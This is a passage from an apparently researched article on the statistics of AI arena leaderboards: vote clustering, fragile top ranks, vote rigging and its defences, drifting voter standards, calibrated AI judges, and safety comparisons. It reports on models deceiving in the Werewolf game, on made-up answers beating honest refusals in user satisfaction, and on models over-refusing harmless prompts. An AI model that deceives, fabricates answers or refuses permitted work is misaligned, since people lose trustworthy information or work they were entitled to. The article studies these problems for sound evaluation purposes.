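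Heavy voters add to the uncertainty in a published rank. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers had cast 22% of them, about 70 votes each, compared with an average of 2.5 for the rest. Timing also adds uncertainty, because news events or changes to the site can affect every vote in a week at once. When Chen and colleagues estimated a trend in the votes, the standard error was 0.07 percentage points if they grouped votes only by pair of models, and 0.18 if they also grouped them by week.

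Prompts are the right unit to resample if many results come from the same few tasks. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) scored 19,928 texts by 18 models for stiff, repetitive writing, but all the texts came from 112 tasks. When they resampled whole tasks, only one of the 18 models had an unambiguous rank. One model's rank interval was ten places wide, largely because three of its 1,120 replies were far too long.

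Roongta and colleagues also cite a study by Garbacea and colleagues that fitted separate Bradley-Terry ratings for each of 115 arena voters. The individual rankings correlated with the overall one at 0.04 on average. Some of that disagreement is probably noise from fitting many ratings to one person's votes, since Elo ratings for the same voters correlated at 0.43. A different group of voters could still produce a different ranking, and resampling individual votes wouldn't measure that uncertainty.

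Game arenas have a similar problem with mirrored battles, in which two models play from the same starting conditions twice, swapping places for the second game. Suppose the starting conditions decide every game, so each model wins once in each of 100 mirrored pairs. Resampling the 200 games separately would give the 50% win rate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Resampling whole pairs correctly gives zero, because swapping places cancels the luck of the starting conditions. In other games, a starting position may suit one model from either side, and resampling games separately would then make the standard error too small.

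### How few votes decide first place

Ratings near the top can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of more than 50,000 votes, removing two (0.003%) changed which model ranked first.

Testing every possible subset of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and refit the ratings to see whether the order changes. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss others. The votes they remove may come from battles between any two models.

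By a rough calculation, removing one win from a system with $n$ votes in even matches lowers its rating by about $347/n$ points. The standard error is $347/\sqrt n$, so removing about $\sqrt n$ wins moves the rating by one standard error. For a system with 10,000 votes, that is 100 wins, or 1% of the votes. If removing two votes changes the leader, the top two systems must have been almost exactly tied, and a sound rank set would already have shown the tie.

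The check is useful because it identifies the votes that matter most, so someone can read them. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were much more robust. They attribute this to the annotators and prompts, though wider gaps between the models would also have this effect. Rankings based on AI judges were no more or less fragile overall than those based on human votes.

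### Vote tampering

Confidence intervals don't account for dishonest votes. Min and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. According to Huang and colleagues, the study found that a few hundred added votes changed the top rankings. The arithmetic above makes that plausible. For a model with 10,000 votes, 300 extra wins add about 10 points, enough to move it up three places where neighbouring models are 3 points apart.

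Min and colleagues tested a defence that filters out votes that conflict with the models' known win rates. The filter reduced the effect of manipulation, but the strongest manipulation still raised its target by more than six places. Honest voters sometimes prefer the weaker model, so strict filtering would also remove honest votes and widen the gaps on the leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) evaluates defences by how many malicious votes a user can cast before the platform detects them. Requiring authentication and analysing voting patterns made manipulation much more expensive but could not rule it out. Giving less weight to repeated prompts may also help. Adding noise to the published ratings made manipulation easier to detect, but more noise made the leaderboard less useful.

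*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recommends verified log-ins, checks for voters whose choices always benefit the same model, and limits on how many battles a user may view without voting. Tampering spread thinly over many accounts remains hard to detect. Log-ins would improve security but would probably also reduce the number of honest votes, making the rankings somewhat less precise.

### When the voters change

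Even honest voters can change their standards. Chen and colleagues studied this in Chatbot Arena's public log of 1.8 million battles from April 2023 to August 2024. They kept the 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed models, meaning dated versions or models with published weights, so that changes in the verdicts were unlikely to come from changes in the models.

The share of voters who chose "both are bad" for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the prompt's language, difficulty and length only reduced the trend to 1.57 points a month. The log doesn't contain the prompts, so harder questions that the difficulty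 labels missed could still explain some of the rise.

Choices between the two answers were steadier, though not stable over the whole period. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, and showed no trend in 2024. From December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below its May 2023 level. A drop from 70% to 65% would cut a rating lead from 147 points to 108.

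The rise in "both are bad" votes can also affect ratings if the arena counts those votes as ties, as CoArena does. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the votes that name a winner. If 64% of votes name a winner and the rest count as half a win for each model, the stronger model leads by 75 rating points. If only 50% name a winner, its lead shrinks to 58. The share of votes naming a winner fell by roughly this much during the first eight months of 2024. Fitting ratings to all periods together therefore makes models compared mostly in 2023 appear further apart than equally different models compared in 2024. Leaving out votes without a winner avoids this, since the lead is then 120 points in both periods.

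A full fit also averages over real changes in what voters want. If A leads B by 40 points in one period and trails by 40 in the next, with 10,000 direct battles in each, the combined fit shows a tie with an interval of about plus or minus 5 points. That narrow interval excludes the true gap in both periods. Using only recent votes would fix this, but halving the number of votes makes the standard error 41% larger.

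Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some fixed models in the arena as references. For each of 18 such models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own trend. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without this correction, a platform tracking each model's approval would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had become worse.

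### Calibrated AI judges as a supplement

An ordinary confidence interval for a rating based on an AI judge does not measure how far the judge differs from people. On the ArenaHard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 won 79% of comparisons under one judge and 49% under another, which moved it from second place to eighth, although the reported margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compares ratings from eight AI judges with ratings from human votes. Each judge evaluated about 25,000 battles among 55 models. When each verdict was converted into a win, loss or tie, the judges put the models in nearly the same order as the human votes did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But their ratings differed from the human ones by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, mostly because the judges exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak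 models.

The conversion discards how close each battle was. Scores of 9 and 8 show a much weaker preference than scores of 8 and 2, but both count as one win. Kargi and Salinas replace the win with a probability, $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the difference in scores and $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability approaches 0 or 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a difference of 1 counts as 62% of a win and a difference of 6 as 95%. With calibrated probabilities, the average error fell to 17.9 points on models held out of the calibration.

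A sample of 240 human votes in even matches would give an error of about that size. But unlike sampling error, the judge's error won't keep shrinking as it evaluates more battles, because part of the error is real disagreement with human voters.

To put an interval around a judge's rating, Kargi and Salinas use conformal prediction, which takes the width from past errors:

1. For each model with a human rating, they divide the judge's error by the resampling standard error of the judge's rating.
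2. They sort these ratios. For a 90% interval based on 54 models, they take the 50th smallest.
3. They multiply it by the new model's standard error. If the ratio is 2.5 and the standard error is 12, the interval is plus or minus 30 points.

This interval should contain the human rating for at least 90% of new models, as long as they resemble the ones used for calibration. That coverage may not hold for a model much stronger than any of those. With simple wins and losses, the typical interval was 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. Using calibrated probabilities instead made the intervals much narrower, with similar coverage.

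Calibrated judges are useful for choosing a new model's first opponents or deciding which of several versions to test with people. They can't determine the order at the top of a leaderboard, where an average error of 17.9 points corresponds to about six places.

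## Using arena ratings to compare the safety of models

Even a precise rating only ranks the systems in a pool by the quality that voters or judges compared. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know whether it does harm less often than some acceptable limit. Ratings can't show this because their zero point is arbitrary.

### What a relative rating leaves out

Suppose an arena sends harmful requests to two models, and a judge picks the safer answer or declares a tie if both answers are harmful or both are safe. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the shares of requests that A and B answer harmfully. If ties count as half-wins, A's average score is

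$$\frac12+\frac{h_B-h_A}{2}$$

If model A answers harmfully 1% of the time and model B 11%, A scores 55% against B and leads by 35 rating points. If the rates are 41% and 51%, A still leads by 35 points. The rate of harmful answers could rise by 40 percentage points for every model in the pool without changing any of the ratings.

Leaving out ties doesn't solve this. If the two models fail independently, failure rates of 1% and 2% give a rating gap of about 120 points, and so do rates of 40% and 57%.

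An arena could estimate absolute failure rates by including a reference model with a known failure rate, though measuring each model's failures directly is simpler. If the reference fails on 2% of requests, a model that leads it by 100 points in decisive battles should fail on about 1.1%. This estimate also assumes that the models fail independently, but a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on others. A model that failed only where the reference also failed would win every decisive battle, so its lead would be infinite.

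Each battle also counts equally, however much harm a bad answer could do. Levtsov and Ustalov appended long random strings to 5% of the outputs in a text-generation dataset. Scores based on edit distance fell sharply, but the Bradley-Terry ranking stayed largely the same. By similar reasoning, a disastrous answer to one prompt in 1,000 would lower an evenly matched model's rating by about a third of a point.

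The "both are bad" button is the closest Chatbot Arena comes to an absolute verdict, but voters don't use a fixed standard when they press it. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the average model of August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, apparently because their standards had risen with the models. In a safety arena, standards could fall instead. If voters got used to harmful answers, their approval could hold steady while the models became less safe.

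### Arenas for safety-related skills

Researchers were comparing answers for safety before Chatbot Arena existed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers from AI assistants, and collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some later arenas rate skills related to safety rather than how safely a model behaves.

One example is Werewolf, a party game that was added to Kaggle's Game Arena in February 2026. Villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves through conversation alone, while the werewolves try to mislead them. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that models play both sides, so the game tests how well they detect manipulation and how well they deceive. Kelly works at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places.

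A high Werewolf rating is hard to interpret as a safety result. Suppose one model wins 70% of its games as a villager and 50% as a werewolf, and another wins 50% as a villager and 70% as a werewolf. If they play both roles equally often, both average 60%, though the second is better at lying. The leaderboard in the announcement gives each model a single rating. Separate ratings for the two roles would distinguish these models, but wouldn't show whether either deceives people outside the game, where it isn't required to.

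Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MemeArena*, rated 15 models on how well they explain what makes a meme harmful. The arena works as follows:

1. GPT-4o invents three readers for each meme, whose backgrounds are closely, moderately or not at all related to it.
2. Each model analyses the meme's harm from each reader's point of view.
3. Four judge models, which also compete in the arena, take turns merging the analyses into a shared guideline.
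4. The judges use the guideline to compare two models' analyses at a time, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their verdicts into ratings.

Gemini 2 came first with a rating of 1448 and won 90% of its comparisons, while LLaVA-NeXT 8B came last with 578 and won 11%. That difference is much too large to be noise. But the second- and third-place models were only 5 points apart after about 800 comparisons each, which is too few to tell which should rank higher.

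The shared guideline made the judges more consistent. On a scale where 1 means a judge's ranking matches the panel's joint ranking, the four judges averaged 0.98 with the guideline and 0.89 when each used its own analysis as the reference. This score measures agreement within the panel, so it can't reveal a bias that all four judges share. The top two models were both on the panel. A good rating suggests a model could help moderators, but a model that understands harmful memes could also be good at making them.

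A judge can also compare harm directly. In *HarmProfile* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reads two models' answers to harmful requests and picks the one that gives more actionable dangerous information. Unlike in an arena battle, the two models may be answering different requests from the same category, so some of the difference between their answers may come from the requests. The study also reports each model's average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests.

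Even when the voters are experts, the models they prefer aren't necessarily the safest. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares a ranking based on pairwise preferences with one in which clinicians' ratings of an answer as unsafe or inaccurate outweighed those preferences. In the adjusted ranking, several cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. The models hadn't all done the same tasks, so the adjusted ranking isn't a general safety ranking either.

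### When a model refuses to answer

Preference votes can penalise a model for correctly refusing a harmful request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena battles. He trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to recognise ethical refusals, technical refusals (such as for lack of current data), and disclaimers followed by an attempt to answer. The classifier was 88% accurate on held-out answers. The last column below counts ties as half-wins.

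| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an answer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal of a flagged prompt | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 33.5% |
| Ethical refusal of an unflagged prompt | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 26% |

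An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. Many of these refusals probably deserved to lose. OpenAI's moderation tool left 70% of the refused prompts unflagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But refusals of flagged prompts also lost about four times as often as they won, so voters probably penalised some justified caution. The data don't show how much, because a flagged prompt doesn't necessarily warrant a refusal.

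The penalty for refusing is small on an ordinary leaderboard because refusals are rare. A model that refuses 2.7% of prompts, the average in this dataset, and scores 50% on the rest would lose about 4 rating points. At a refusal rate of 10%, it would lose 15. On a set of harmful prompts, a careful model that refused half of them, scoring 33.5% when it refused and 50% otherwise, would lose 58 points.

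Pasch controls for the model and answer length, but the prompts that draw refusals may differ from others in ways that also affect the vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, deals with this by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. He studied 15 models in two public chat logs, which gave 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, while the other six showed no clear effect. The results suggest that refusals themselves put off some users, though leaving a chat isn't the same as voting against an answer.

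Asking voters which answer is more appropriate might not solve the problem. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, although explaining a refusal made it more acceptable. A model that honestly refuses could therefore lose votes to one that makes up an answer.

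These preferences also give providers a reason to loosen their models' safeguards. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) model users' choices on LMArena and conclude that stricter moderation by proprietary models helps lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts.

Simply rewarding refusals would favor models that refuse indiscriminately, so a comparison needs refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports human ratings and safety benchmark results for ten models trained by AI agents. The model with the lowest risk on the FORTRESS benchmark refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for the reference model, NVIDIA Instruct. Three others refused only 54 to 64% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, while the reference model refused 99%.

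### Testing that a new model is not much worse

A provider replacing an old model may only need to show that the new one isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, can show this. It assumes that the new model is worse by at least a chosen margin, and the model passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will rarely find a difference between any two models.

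Take a margin of 20 rating points. A model exactly 20 points behind wins 47.125% of decisive battles, while an equally good one wins 50%. The test should pass the first only 5% of the time and the second 80% of the time. These targets correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of battles needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.25}{(0.5-0.47125)^2}\approx 1{,}870$$

The new model passes if it wins at least 917 of the 1,870 battles, which puts it no more than about 7 points behind. A model that is really 10 points worse would pass about a third of the time. The test would need about 300 battles for a margin of 50 points and about 7,470 for a margin of 10 points.

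All of these must be decisive battles between the old and new models. Battles against other systems can replace them only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Voters on Chatbot Arena pick a winner about 64% of the time, so the arena would have to schedule about 2,900 battles. If voters cast several votes each and this multiplied the variance by 1.9, as in the earlier example, the test would need 1.9 times as many battles.

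Comparing models on rare failures takes far more battles. If the old and new models each answer 2% of harmful requests unsafely, and they fail independently, only 3.9% of battles will have one safe answer and one unsafe one, so getting 1,870 decisive results would take about 48,000 battles.

A modest share of missing battles can also hide a difference larger than the margin. If the two models split the recorded battles evenly but 6% of scheduled battles have no result, the new model could be 21 points worse, since it might have lost all the missing ones. When sampling error is included, even fewer missing battles can change the result. A new model with 935 wins in 1,870 recorded battles passes the test, but it fails if another 40 battles, about 2% of the schedule, are missing and the arena counts them as losses.

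In a safety test, the missing results may well come from the most harmful prompts. When Kireyev used an AI model to label refusals, OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the requests, and a second model had to label those answers. An arena with an AI judge could lose verdicts the same way.

Passing the test shows only that the new model is close to the old one. If the old one is unsafe, the new one probably is too. Small declines can also add up. If each of five successive releases were 10 points worse than its predecessor, the fifth would be 50 points behind the original model and win only 43% of battles against it. Each release could pass against its predecessor, so the provider should also compare it with a fixed earlier model.

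### What a safety comparison should publish

Some of the safeguards in this table are already common practice. Others are inferences from the statistics of arenas and have less direct support.

| What to publish | Failure it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed opponents and anchor | A changing pool hides a gradual decline | Anchors are established for setting the scale; using them to track safety is an inference |
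| Pairing probabilities | The schedule changes the order, and outsiders can't correct for it | Established in statistical theory; Arena publishes its rules but not all the numbers |
| Answer refusals, separately for harmful and harmless prompts | Voters penalise caution, or a model looks safe because it refuses everything | Established in safety benchmarks |
| Declined pairings and forfeits, by opponent and cause | Missing battles conceal losses | Inference from the possible bias |
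| A stopping rule set beforehand | Someone ends the test during a lucky run | Established in statistics; its use for safety arenas is an inference |
| All tested variants and their results | A provider shows only the luckiest variant | Proposed for arenas; Arena lets providers keep some scores private |
| An absolute measure of harm | The best model in an unsafe pool looks safe | Established in safety evaluation |

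Counts are useful only if readers can check that they agree. Roongta and colleagues found that the counter on their writing-quality arena showed 1,587 accepted votes. Each vote involves two models, so the models' records should have contained 3,174 entries, but they contained 2,914. The 260 missing entries may have an innocent explanation, such as models outside the study or a cap on votes per visitor, but the vote log had not been published, so the researchers couldn't rebuild the ratings to check. In a non-inferiority test, a gap of about 8% could hide a difference well over 20 points.

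The list of variants matters because each variant gives the provider another chance to pass. Suppose a provider tests ten variants, all exactly 20 points worse than the old model, in separate tests that each have a 5% error rate. The chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the provider declares all ten in advance, it can test each at a 0.5% error rate and keep the total chance of a false pass to at most 5%. These stricter tests need more battles to keep 80% power.

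To measure safety in absolute terms, an evaluator can send harmful requests to one model and count the failures. If none of 3,000 independently chosen requests produces a harmful answer, the failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The evaluator can compare this bound directly with a maximum acceptable rate, but the bound doesn't cover other kinds of request or new ways around the safeguards.

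The evaluator should also publish the judge's instructions, because absolute scores depend on them. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a judge evaluated the same answers from six models under 12 differently worded prompts. For copyright requests, the wording changed the measured rate of harmful answers by as much as 39.6 percentage points. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, while some in the middle changed order. A model with a failure rate close to the limit could therefore pass or fail solely because of how the judge's prompt was worded.
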